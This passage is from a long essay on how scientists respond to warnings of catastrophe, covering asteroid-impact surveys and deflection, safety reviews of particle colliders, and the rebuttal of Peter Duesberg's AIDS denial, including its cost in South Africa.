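The second workshop, held in January 1992, gave people a better reason to be suspicious. It took place at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, and the organisers kept reporters out. The dominant figure was Edward Teller, who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb and campaigned for the "Star Wars" missile defence programme. His protégé Lowell Wood had written that any asteroid more than four metres wide would get through the atmosphere and explode on impact, and that such asteroids killed hundreds of people a year on average.

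This was false, because the atmosphere destroys objects that small. Morrison (2003) recalls that some astronomers wondered whether it was a coincidence that Wood's asteroids were about the size of a nuclear missile. He and Shoemaker explained the mistake in the first session, and nobody asked a question. The weapons scientists then gave talk after talk on shooting down four-metre asteroids. Teller suggested developing a bomb a million times more powerful than any yet built.

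The Cold War had just ended, and the laboratories needed new work. The astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleague Steven Ostro thought the laboratories' proposals were dangerous as well as self-interested. Sagan and Ostro (1994) pointed out in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* that a country that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. They put the natural risk of a catastrophic impact at one in a few thousand per century, and thought the risk of misuse was probably much higher. They supported a survey, but opposed building a defence until it found a threat. There would usually be decades of warning, and later technology would be cheaper and safer. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* replies that asteroids make poor weapons because they are indiscriminate, hard to conceal and usable only once.

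The astronomers openly contradicted the laboratories but continued to meet them. Chapman refused to be listed as an author of the Los Alamos report and published his criticisms in an appendix to the proceedings. The next year a US Air Force officer organised a meeting at Erice in Sicily and invited reporters and leading critics of Star Wars. By then Teller had accepted that small asteroids were harmless and that a survey from the ground made sense, but he still wanted to practise using nuclear explosives on real asteroids. Almost everyone else disagreed. The final statement said that "many of us" thought building and testing such systems could wait.

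Mellor (2007) is more critical of these contacts. She argues in *Colliding Worlds* that the astronomers told stories in which technology saves the world, and that these stories drew them towards military solutions and helped to legitimise weapons in space. This is a serious criticism of the contacts, but it doesn't undermine the astronomers' estimate of the danger, because Shoemaker had worked out the rate of impacts from craters and telescope searches before Teller took an interest. The astronomers also had something to gain, since they wanted telescopes. The best protection against both groups' interests was evidence that outsiders could check, and Wood's claim failed that check.

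### How Chapman and Morrison calculated the risk

Chapman and Morrison estimated that a person has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of dying in an asteroid or comet impact. That is roughly the chance of dying in an aeroplane crash, as Ball told newspaper readers in *Beware bolts from the blue*. *The Impact Hazard* (Morrison, Chapman and Slovic, 1993), a companion chapter written with a psychologist who studies risk, explains the calculation.

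Researchers first estimated the rate of impacts from the number of craters on the Moon's plains, whose age they knew from rocks that astronauts had brought back. They then decided how big an impact would have to be to throw up enough dust to ruin harvests around the world. They chose an energy of 500,000 megatons of TNT, which corresponds to an asteroid between one and two kilometres wide. An impact at least that large happens on Earth about once every 500,000 years. Finally, they assumed that such an impact would kill 1.5 billion people, a little over a quarter of the world's population at the time.

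A toll of 1.5 billion deaths every 500,000 years averages 3,000 deaths a year. For a world population of 5.5 billion, this is a risk of about 1 in 2 million per person each year, or 1 in 26,000 over a 70-year life. Tsunamis from somewhat smaller impacts raise the lifetime risk to about 1 in 20,000. Impacts as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs are so rare that they add only about 50 deaths a year to the average.

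The rate of impacts is the most certain part of this calculation. The energy needed for a global catastrophe could be ten times higher or lower, so the result could be anywhere from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 100,000. Even this range leaves out most of the uncertainty about deaths, since nobody knows how many people would survive a year without harvests. The result is also an average, and in almost every century nobody dies this way. Sagan and Ostro noted that smoking was killing a thousand times as many people as impacts do on average.

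### Why a survey was easy to justify

The survey was a bargain even if the estimate of 3,000 deaths a year was badly wrong. That estimate implies an average of 300,000 deaths over a century. The Spaceguard committee thought its telescopes could find the objects responsible for about three-quarters of the danger. If engineers could then deflect any that were on course to hit the Earth, the $300 million survey would cost about $1,300 per death prevented, on average. If the true risk were 50 times smaller, the cost per death prevented would still be only about $67,000. Deflection would cost extra, but only if the survey found a threat.

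Each discovery also reduced the uncertainty. Before astronomers find an asteroid, they can give only the average odds that something like it will hit the Earth. Once they have tracked it well, they can usually calculate its path for the next century, and they almost always find that it will miss. Chapman put the chance of an impact by an object larger than one kilometre at about 1 in 1,000 per century. If asteroids were the only danger, finding 90% of them and showing that they will miss would cut this to 1 in 10,000.

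Kitcher's model of divided labour assigns no value to negative answers, but these were most of what the government was paying for in the asteroid survey. Sceptics and believers could also agree in advance on what the survey would show if either side was right. People who feared that particle colliders might destroy the Earth had no comparable test to offer.

The survey also showed that the people who had asked for it had overestimated the number of large asteroids. In 1994 Sagan and Ostro estimated that there were about 2,000 Earth-crossing asteroids as large as one kilometre. In *The hazard of near-Earth asteroid impacts on earth*, Chapman (2004) reported an estimate of 1,100 for all near-Earth asteroids of that size.

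### From Jupiter to the 90% goal

In 1993 Shoemaker, his wife Carolyn and David Levy discovered Comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 in orbit around Jupiter. Its fragments crashed into the planet in July 1994 and left dark spots as large as the Earth, which amateurs could see through small telescopes. The crash hardly changed the estimated risk to the Earth, because Jupiter is hit at least a thousand times more often. But it made impacts seem real, and Congress asked NASA for a new plan before the last fragment fell.

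Shoemaker chaired the committee and again finished late. By 1995 public interest had faded. His committee thought a ten-year search costing about $60 million could find two-thirds of the threatening objects, but NASA advised Congress not to start it because money was short.

A false alarm revived the idea in March 1998, when astronomers announced that a mile-wide asteroid called 1997 XF11 might hit the Earth in 2028, then withdrew the warning the next day. Congress held hearings in May. NASA had recently adopted the goal of finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids larger than one kilometre within ten years, and now promised to roughly double its spending on searches, from less than $2 million a year.

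The scientific estimate had barely changed in the 17 years since Snowmass. Congress and NASA were responding largely to publicity. The delay was much less dangerous than the delay over BSE, because with one catastrophe every 500,000 years, the chance of one in those 17 years was about 1 in 30,000.

In 2011, a few years after the deadline, NASA announced that astronomers had found more than 90% of the asteroids larger than one kilometre. None of them is on course to hit the Earth in the next century. The agency had spent roughly $4 million a year on the search, or about $50 million in total, though the Air Force had supplied some of the telescopes.

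Smaller asteroids have been harder to find, because one 140 metres wide reflects only about a fiftieth as much light as one a kilometre wide. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of those at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but by 2025 astronomers had found less than half of an estimated 25,000. In 2022 NASA committed $1.2 billion to a space telescope to speed up the search. This second survey is worse value for money than the first, since it costs far more and these asteroids would devastate a region but probably not the world. Astronomers now know of 43,227 near-Earth asteroids of all sizes, according to the European Space Agency's *Newsletter December 2026*.

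### Testing a deflection

In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid 151 metres wide that orbits a larger one. Astronomers timed the orbit from the ground and found that the crash had shortened it by about 33 minutes, from nearly 12 hours. NASA had defined success as a change of at least 73 seconds.

ESA's Hera spacecraft reached the asteroids Didymos and Dimorphos in November 2026. Scientists had not known whether they would find an enormous crater, a changed shape or hardly any difference. They found that a stadium-sized crater had flattened one face of Dimorphos, while other areas looked untouched.

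These surprises support Teller's argument that people have to experiment on asteroids to learn how they respond, although NASA's experiment didn't use a bomb. Sagan and Ostro had set aside methods like DART's as too weak or too far in the future, but they were right that waiting would bring safer methods. An asteroid one kilometre wide would have about 300 times the mass of Dimorphos, so a single spacecraft like DART would move it far less. In 2013, a Center for Public Integrity investigation found that researchers at Los Alamos were still studying nuclear explosions for such cases.

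### The asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024 and soon realised that it might hit the Earth in 2032. The published odds passed 1% on 27 January 2025. Two days later, the International Asteroid Warning Network sent the United Nations its first formal warning, under a procedure more than ten years old (Space Daily, *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold*, 2026). The odds reached about 3% in February and fell almost to zero within a week.

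When astronomers track an asteroid that will narrowly miss the Earth, the estimated chance of a collision usually rises as measurements improve and then falls to zero, which can look like indecision. Suppose, with invented figures, that astronomers know only that the asteroid will pass somewhere along a line a million kilometres long, and that the Earth, nearly 13,000 kilometres wide, lies on that line. If every position is equally likely, the chance of a collision is about 1.3%. Better measurements might shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres. If the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3.2%, even though the asteroid's path has not changed. Once the line is short enough to exclude the Earth, the chance drops to zero.

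For another year the asteroid seemed to have a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon. NASA (2026) announced that observations with the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026 showed it would miss the lunar surface by about 21,200 kilometres. The asteroid is about 61 metres wide and cannot hit the Earth or the Moon for at least a century, according to *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026).

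Waiting until the network was sure would have avoided weeks of alarming headlines, but it would also have left governments less than eight years to agree on a response and carry it out if the asteroid had been on course to hit. *Enabling planetary defense* (Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin, 2026) cites the episode as a reason to have international agreements ready before the next warning.

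## Particle colliders and the fear of destroying the Earth

In July 1999 *Scientific American* printed a letter from a reader, Walter Wagner, about the danger of black holes from the new Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). The collider, at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, was about to smash gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that RHIC could not make black holes, but he mentioned another possibility, a hypothetical particle called a strangelet. He compared it to "ice-9", a fictional substance that freezes any ocean it touches. Wilczek called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts that reporters were soon calling. Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to report on the danger.

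This danger would not exist until physicists switched the collider on, so nobody could search for it the way astronomers had searched the sky for asteroids. Physicists could also avoid it completely by leaving the collider off.

### Three ways to destroy a planet

The four physicists, Jaffe, Busza and two colleagues, published their findings in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. The paper begins with black holes, which form when enough mass is squeezed into a small enough space. On a scale where 1 means a black hole, the physicists put RHIC's collisions at no more than 10⁻²².

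The second fear was vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, like a ball resting in a hollow partway down a hill. A violent collision might knock a tiny region into a lower state, and the change would spread at the speed of light, destroying everything in its path. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees pointed out that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been colliding with each other throughout the history of the universe. About 10⁴⁷ of these collisions resembled RHIC's and happened close enough that any vacuum decay they caused would have reached us by now. RHIC would make only about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so its chance of causing vacuum decay is at most about 2 × 10⁻³⁶. Gold nuclei are rarer than iron in cosmic rays, and counting only gold collisions raises the limit to 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

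Strangelets, small lumps of matter containing many strange quarks, were harder to dismiss. Ordinary nuclei consist of up and down quarks, and strange quarks normally decay almost at once. But in 1984 Edward Witten suggested that matter with many strange quarks might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A positively charged strangelet would gather electrons and remain harmless, like an atom, but a negatively charged one would attract and absorb a nucleus. It would then become positive, capture electrons until it was negative again, and absorb another nucleus. This might continue until the whole Earth was a ball about 100 metres in radius.

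According to Jaffe and colleagues, four things would have to be true for this to happen:

- Strange matter is stable without the enormous pressure found inside a neutron star.
- Lumps small enough to come out of a collision last long enough to do harm.
- The most stable form of strange matter has a negative charge.
- The collider can make a lump of it.

They thought each of these unlikely, especially the last. A strangelet is cold by nuclear standards and a collision is extremely hot, so making one would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. Earlier experiments suggested that each extra proton or neutron in a clump cuts the chance of forming it to about 2%, and that each strange quark cuts it to about 20%. Starting from a nucleus of two particles, which most collisions produce, the chance of reaching 20 particles with 22 strange quarks is roughly

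0.02¹⁸ × 0.2²² ≈ 10⁻⁴⁶.

Over RHIC's lifetime this comes to about 2 × 10⁻³⁵.

### Why slow particles spoiled the argument

Physicists cannot calculate the properties of strange matter reliably, so they also looked for evidence that didn't depend on theory. The Moon has no atmosphere, so iron nuclei have been striking the iron in its soil for about five billion years. Roughly 2 × 10²² of these collisions were at least as energetic as RHIC's, and the Moon has not turned into strange matter.

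In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) found a gap in this argument. RHIC's two beams meet head-on with equal momentum, so a new particle could emerge almost at rest. When a cosmic ray hits the stationary Moon, its momentum carries the products forward at nearly the speed of light. A strangelet moving faster than about a tenth of that speed would probably break up when it hit another nucleus. The Moon might have survived because any strangelets produced there moved too fast and broke up, while a slow one from RHIC could come to rest in the walls of the building and start growing.

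To close the gap, they considered pairs of cosmic rays that meet nearly head-on in space. Such collisions are rare, but their products would be slow. Any strangelets would drift in the galaxy until a cloud of gas collapsed into a star and took them along, and they would then consume the star in something like a supernova. Let *p* be the chance that one collision makes a slow, dangerous strangelet. From measurements of cosmic rays, Dar and colleagues estimated that a typical star would contain one with a probability of about 10¹⁶*p*. A galaxy with 2.5 × 10¹⁰ stars would then lose about 2.5 × 10¹⁶*p* of them a year, averaged over ten billion years. A typical galaxy has no more than about five supernovae per thousand years, and astronomers would have noticed if strangelets were adding half as many again, or 0.0025 a year. So

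*p* < 0.0025 / (2.5 × 10¹⁶) = 10⁻¹⁹.

At 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, RHIC's chance of destroying the Earth was less than 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years.

This repair also had a gap. A strangelet that lasted longer than a ten-millionth of a second could stop in RHIC's shielding. But if it lasted much less than the millions of years a star takes to form, it would decay in space before reaching one. The Moon argument covers such strangelets unless they also emerge only at low speeds. Jaffe and colleagues thought this combination highly contrived but conceded that there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit". In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) examined these loopholes and agreed that they did not affect the theoretical arguments.

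### How small is small enough?

Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, then asked how small the risk had to be before anyone should run the experiment. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003), he multiplied the published limits on the risk by a world population of six billion. The table shows the results of his method for each limit.

| Evidence | Highest chance of disaster in ten years | Highest expected deaths |
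|---|---|---|
| Moon: iron on iron, lower energy | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Supernovae | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Moon: gold on iron, lower energy | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Moon: iron on iron, RHIC energy | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
| Moon: gold on iron, RHIC energy | No useful limit | No useful limit |

Kent's multiplication is right, though until 2015 his paper misstated the 10⁻⁵ limit as 2 × 10⁻⁵. These figures are upper limits, and he stressed that the true risk may be zero. But if a limit is the only reassurance available, people should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were equal to that limit. Kent thought no government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people through a radiation leak.

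The first version of the Brookhaven review said that even a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the reviewers removed this claim, declined to decide what risk was acceptable, and relied on theory instead. In April 2003, Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original version. Kent thought the laboratory should have sought government approval again. He also found a mistake by Dar and colleagues, who had said it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Their upper limit on the risk, 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, allowed up to a 63% chance of disaster over that period.

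Physicists had no agreed standard for how small a risk of destroying the Earth was acceptable. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said he would have cancelled the first test if the chance of igniting the atmosphere were above three in a million. Hans Bethe, who worked on the problem at Los Alamos, thought Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head". Kent started instead from British rules on nuclear waste, which tolerate about a one in a million chance per year of killing around five people. Scaling this up to the world's population gives an acceptable risk of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or about 10⁻²² if future generations are counted.

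Álvaro De Rújula, one of the three physicists behind the supernova limit, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the risk by the world's population. This is a weak reply, since such multiplication is meant for weighing a small chance of a large loss. A better objection is that physics has benefits, which might include discoveries that save lives. Kent accepted this, but said that benefits can justify a risk without making it negligible. Some people at Brookhaven and CERN suggested tolerating any risk smaller than that of extinction by asteroid, about 10⁻⁹ a year. Kent answered that facing an unavoidable danger does not excuse adding another by choice.

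### Black holes at CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was meanwhile building the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Dar and colleagues had warned that their supernova argument would be about 53,000 times weaker for the LHC's collisions between lead nuclei. On the same assumptions, the upper limit on the risk would have been as high as about 1 in 1,000 over ten years.

By 2008 physicists had better evidence about the LHC's safety from RHIC, though they could get it only by running the machine that people had feared. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), CERN's official safety report, says that the mix of particles from RHIC matches what a furnace at 1.6 trillion degrees would produce. The speeds of those particles also support the assumptions behind the Moon argument. Since the density of protons and neutrons left after a collision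 falls as the energy rises, the LHC should be even less likely than RHIC to make strangelets.

The argument about black holes had changed more. The 1999 reviewers had assumed ordinary gravity and called black holes at any foreseeable accelerator "a pipe dream". Within a few years, theorists were discussing how to study them at the LHC. If space has extra dimensions too small to see, gravity could be much stronger at very short distances, and collisions might make microscopic black holes. Stephen Hawking had shown in the 1970s that black holes should emit radiation and evaporate, and ones this small would vanish almost instantly. But no experiment had detected this radiation, and some physicists hoped to test his prediction at the LHC. Critics reasonably asked why the world's safety should depend on a theory that still needed testing.

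Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, therefore assumed that Hawking was wrong and the black holes were stable. Most would start with an electric charge. Cosmic rays would have made the same objects, and electrical forces would have stopped them inside the Earth or, if they were heavier, the Sun. The Earth and Sun have survived for billions of years, so charged black holes must be harmless.

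Neutral black holes were the difficult case. Those made by cosmic rays would pass straight through the Earth and the Sun, whereas a few made by the LHC might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold. Giddings and Mangano therefore turned to white dwarfs, burnt-out stars dense enough to stop even a fast neutral black hole. They calculated how quickly one would grow in the Earth and in a white dwarf, using the most pessimistic assumptions for each, which meant the fastest growth in the Earth and the slowest in the star.

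The answer depends on the distance at which gravity returns to its normal strength. If this is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would grow so slowly that the Sun would die first. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes would already have destroyed very old white dwarfs that astronomers can still see. Every possible distance falls in at least one of these ranges, so the Earth would not be in danger. Neutron stars, which are denser still, gave further evidence, although their magnetic fields deflect many cosmic rays and make the calculation less certain.

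### When the safety argument is wrong

Later that year Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, raised a problem that applies to any very low estimate of risk. Let X be the disaster, and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. The argument is either sound or unsound, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The chance that two things both happen is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. This gives

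P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

A safety report supplies only P(X|A), the chance of disaster if its own reasoning is correct. Suppose it puts this at one in a billion. Suppose also that such arguments fail one time in 1,000, and that when one fails the chance of disaster is one in 10,000. Then

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁷,

or about one in ten million. This is a hundred times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. With a world population of 6.5 billion, the expected deaths rise from about 6.5 to about 650. Refining the original calculation until it gave one in a trillion would lower the total by only 1%.

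Michelangelo Mangano told a conference in Oxford that the chance of a black hole disaster was below 10⁻⁴⁰. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) similarly objects that nobody can be that sure of an argument.

A failure rate of one in 1,000 is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals do. The supernova argument has about 30 steps, and if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the whole argument would fail about 0.3% of the time. It did contain a mistake, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so they would observe the Earth's survival whether the universe was dangerous or safe.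 For the same reason, years of harmless running at RHIC and the LHC are poor evidence that the risk was low.

### What physicists can say in reply

The formula requires a value for P(X|not A), which nobody has a good way to estimate. Jaffe and colleagues had already pointed out, in discussing strangelets, that finding a flaw in a safety limit does not make the disaster any more likely. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for the flaw they had found, they put the risk below 10⁻¹² a year, a limit about 2,000 times stricter than the old one.

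Giddings and Mangano also had more than one line of defence, which Ord and colleagues praised. The white dwarf argument matters only if space has extra dimensions of the right kind and black holes fail to evaporate but still lose their charge. Losing charge depends on much the same quantum physics as evaporation. If physicists are wrong about evaporation, black holes would therefore probably keep their charge, and the survival of the Earth and the Sun would show that such black holes are harmless.

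Ord and colleagues still thought the LHC needed more analysis. If people would accept 1,000 expected deaths and the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, the probability of disaster given that failure would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume this without a further argument. Their view seems too pessimistic for black holes, because many separate parts of physics would have to be wrong in the right combination to cause a disaster. It is fairer for strangelets, where the theory is less complete.

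Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that with no known mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel. The same reasoning helps distinguish cranks who predict the end of the world from people whose warnings deserve an answer. Wagner's warning deserved one because physicists had already published a mechanism by which a strangelet might grow.

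### Judges and reviewers

Opponents of the LHC asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the machine, but the court dismissed the case, *Sancho v. US Department of Energy*, in 2008 because it lacked jurisdiction. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, reports that no lawsuit had reached a ruling on the danger itself, and CERN has legal immunity in France and Switzerland, where the collider lies. A judge who heard the case would have struggled to find a neutral witness, because nearly 9,000 physicists were officially involved in CERN's experiments, and CERN said that half the world's particle physicists came there for their research.

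The safety reviewers were not independent in any ordinary sense. Brookhaven's director chose the panel for RHIC, and all four members received research funding from the US Department of Energy, which pays for the laboratory. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz worked at or were affiliated with CERN, which was planning similar experiments. CERN's management commissioned the 2008 report from five physicists, four of them at CERN. One of the four was Mangano, whose paper with Steven Giddings of the University of California, Santa Barbara, supplied much of the report's argument about black holes.

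This matters more for judging what risk to accept than for the calculations. Anyone with the training can check a calculation, and physicists did find faults in one another's. Dar and colleagues exposed the weakness in the Moon argument even though they wanted the experiments to go ahead. But calling a 1 in 10,000 limit comfortable was a decision on behalf of everyone on Earth, and expertise in particle physics gave the reviewers no special authority to make it. Kent wanted people with no stake in the experiment to take part in such decisions, though CERN had helped to pay for his own work. Ord and colleagues suggested that one team assess the risk while another tries to show that the danger is real.

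### The cost of answering

The Brookhaven panel reported within about three months of Wagner's letter and saw no reason to delay the machine. Giddings and Mangano spent nine months on their study. These studies and the other papers cost very little for a field in which CERN alone had a budget of about $900 million a year. Through this work, physicists replaced a poor argument about black holes with a much better one and found the errors in their first reassurances.

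Kent asked for research well before any risky experiment, and for agreement in advance on how much risk to allow. Physicists have at least begun to do the early research. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, examined a machine about seven times as powerful as the LHC while it was still a proposal. They worked out which theories of extra dimensions would let a stable black hole consume the Earth before the Sun dies, then checked those theories against the survival of white dwarfs and neutron stars.

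## AIDS denial and the tests for who is owed a hearing

Physicists who answered the fears about colliders found mistakes in their own safety arguments. AIDS researchers gained less from answering Peter Duesberg, a virologist at the University of California, Berkeley. In 1987 he argued in the journal *Cancer Research* that HIV, the virus that other researchers blamed for AIDS, was harmless. He later argued that recreational drugs and AZT, the first treatment for HIV, cause the disease. Gulf Today's *Farewell to Duesberg, a godfather of scientific disinformation* (2026), a column published after his death in January 2026, quotes him calling the virus "a pussycat". He reassured people about HIV and warned them about AZT, so anyone who believed him had a reason to refuse treatment.

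Duesberg had better credentials than most dissenters and as strong a claim as anyone to a hearing about HIV. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Studies Rebut Controversial AIDS Theory* (1993), he was the first virologist to map the genetic structure of retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and belonged to the National Academy of Sciences.

### The debate in *Science*

In July 1988 *Science* printed both sides of the argument. In *HIV is Not the Cause of AIDS*, Duesberg relied on Robert Koch's nineteenth-century postulates and on what he called the cardinal rules of virology. Under Koch's postulates, a microbe causes a disease if researchers find it in every case, isolate it, and produce the disease by giving it to a new host. Most of the evidence implicating HIV was antibodies, which usually mean that the body has fought off an infection. Duesberg wanted proof that the virus was still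 active when people fell ill.

Blattner, Gallo and Temin (1988) replied that in every group researchers had followed, people caught HIV first and developed AIDS later. They described a newborn who developed AIDS after receiving blood from a donor with HIV, while her twin and her mother, who received no blood, stayed healthy. Blattner and his colleagues conceded that nobody fully understood how the virus caused AIDS, but argued that doctors can know what causes a disease without knowing how it does so.

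Duesberg answered that AIDS cases from transfusions had doubled to 752 among American adults in the year to May 1988, three years after blood banks began testing for HIV. But he himself put the average delay between transfusion and illness at eight years, so people infected before testing began were still falling ill. He also compared HIV to the "slow viruses" that scientists had blamed for kuru and Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease but never found. Prusiner's work on prions supports his doubts about those viruses, but both diseases were still infectious.

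Some of the early engagement was unfriendly. In April 1988 leading AIDS researchers held a forum in Washington on Duesberg's claims. Harry Rubin, a Berkeley colleague of Duesberg's who took part, said its purpose was to "lynch" him. Barinaga, in *Good Scientists, Bad Science?*, thought the word might be a bit too strong.

Duesberg's best objection was that HIV seemed too inactive to destroy anyone's immune system, and researchers took years to answer it properly. NIAID's *The Relationship between the Human Immunodeficiency Virus and the Acquired Immunodeficiency Syndrome* (1995), a review by the US government's institute for infectious diseases, describes the answer. With better methods, laboratories found the virus in virtually all AIDS patients. In 1995 researchers reported that an infected person loses and replaces more than a billion CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV attacks, every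 day.

### Studies that could tell drugs from infection

Many Americans with AIDS had both HIV and a history of drug use, so doctors could not tell which one caused the disease by studying only these patients. They needed to study drug users without HIV and people with HIV who did not use drugs.

Two long-running studies included drug users without HIV. In San Francisco, researchers recruited 1,027 single men in 1984, followed them for eight years and asked about their drug use every six months. By the end, 215 of the 445 gay men with HIV had developed AIDS, but none of the 367 gay men without it had. If HIV made no difference, about 97 of those AIDS cases should have been among the uninfected gay men. None of the 215 heterosexual men developed AIDS either, although they used most drugs about as heavily. The comparison with heterosexual men is weaker because only the gay men were heavy users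 of nitrite inhalants, or "poppers", which were among the drugs Duesberg blamed.

In Vancouver, 136 of 365 gay men with HIV developed AIDS, while none of 350 without HIV did. Nitrite use was equally common (88%) among the infected men who developed AIDS and those who did not. About 196 of the uninfected men (56%) had also used nitrites. If nitrites had caused AIDS in these men at the same rate as in the infected users, about 73 of them would have developed AIDS.

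In 1993, both teams published studies designed to test Duesberg's theory. Warren Winkelstein, one of the San Francisco researchers, told the Los Angeles Times that many scientists avoided arguing with Duesberg because it was "not very rewarding", but that his team had felt a responsibility to do it.

In *Can Epidemiology Determine Whether Drugs or HIV Cause AIDS?*, Duesberg (1993) called their conclusions "worthless". He did find one real fault in the San Francisco team's work. A published graph showed infected men with "no drug use" losing immune cells, but the team's own tables listed every gay man in the study as at least a light user of nitrites. The team admitted that "none/light" might have been a clearer label.

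Duesberg's main objection was that neither team had measured how much of each drug the men had taken over their lives. He thought infected men had probably taken more. But the difference would have to be enormous to explain the results. Even if infected men used so many more drugs that each case of AIDS had a 90% chance of being in an infected man, the chance that all 136 Vancouver cases would be in infected men is 0.9¹³⁶, or about one in 1.7 million.

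He also complained that doctors partly defined AIDS by HIV, and so would not diagnose it in an uninfected man. Counting deaths avoids this problem. NIAID reports that in Vancouver, 101 infected men died, six of them from causes unrelated to HIV. Only two uninfected men died, one of a heart attack and one by suicide.

Neither study tested Duesberg's claim about AZT. By his count, 132 of the 157 San Francisco men who developed AIDS after the drug's introduction in 1987 had taken it. A trial had already produced good evidence on AZT. Doctors gave 145 patients the drug and 137 a placebo, and within six months, one patient on AZT and 19 on the placebo had died. But the trial was too short to show what the drug did over several years.

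In 1994 *Science* spent three months investigating Duesberg's claims. Goodman's *A Controversy That Will Not Die* calls the resulting eight-page report highly unusual because it was about a single researcher. According to AIDSTruth's *Science Magazine Special News Report*, a summary on a website that opposes AIDS denial, the journal concluded that neither AZT nor illicit drugs cause the immune deficiency found in AIDS. It also found that Duesberg and his critics agreed that the best test was to study people with haemophilia.

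People with haemophilia lack a protein that makes blood clot, and doctors treat them with concentrates made from donated blood. Between 1979 and 1986 some of this blood carried HIV. Whether a patient caught the virus depended largely on which batches he received, not on how he lived.

Darby, Ewart and colleagues (1995), in *Mortality before and after HIV infection in the complete UK population*, used a national register of 6,278 British men and boys with haemophilia, 1,227 of whom had caught HIV. Among patients with severe haemophilia, about 8 in 1,000 died each year from 1977 to 1984. Between 1985 and 1992, the rate stayed at 8 for uninfected patients, but for infected patients it rose to 81 by 1991–92. In total, 403 infected patients died, compared with 60 expected at the death rates of uninfected patients. Darby and colleagues therefore attributed 85% of the deaths among infected patients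 to HIV.

AZT could not have started this increase. The extra death rate among infected patients was already 19 per 1,000 a year in 1985–86 and 34 in 1987–88, and British doctors did not widely treat them with AZT until about 1989. The clotting treatment itself did not cause the increase either. Patients with severe haemophilia received far more of it than those with milder forms, yet the extra death rate among infected patients was about the same in both groups.

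Duesberg had written that researchers could rule out drugs as the cause of AIDS by finding people who developed it without taking them. NIAID describes a laboratory worker who accidentally caught a purified strain of HIV and had no other risk factor. The worker developed a pneumonia typical of AIDS 68 months later and first took an HIV drug 15 months after that. By the end of 1995, researchers had answered each of Duesberg's main claims, though he did not accept their answers.

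### Mbeki's panel and the cost of delay

In 1999 President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa was under pressure to provide AZT, both as a treatment and to stop pregnant women passing HIV to their babies. He refused, calling the drug toxic, and then questioned whether HIV caused AIDS. In 2000 he convened a panel of about thirty experts, including Duesberg and many others who rejected the mainstream view. Like CERRIE, the British radiation committee, the panel failed to reach agreement, and its 2001 report gave each side's recommendations separately.

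More than 5,000 scientists and doctors signed a reply, the Durban Declaration, which *Nature* published in July 2000, just before an international AIDS conference in Durban. The declaration called the evidence that HIV causes AIDS "clear-cut, exhaustive and unambiguous". Signatures are not evidence, but South Africans could learn from them how few experts agreed with Duesberg, which was not apparent from the panel's membership.

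Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*, estimated how many lives were lost because of the government's policy between 2000 and 2005. For each year, they compared the share of patients who received HIV drugs with their estimate of the share the country could have treated, given falling drug prices and growing foreign aid. They then multiplied the difference by the number of AIDS deaths to get the number of lives lost.

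| Year | AIDS deaths | Share treated | Share the country could have treated | Lives lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 270,000 | under 3% | 5% | 5,400 |
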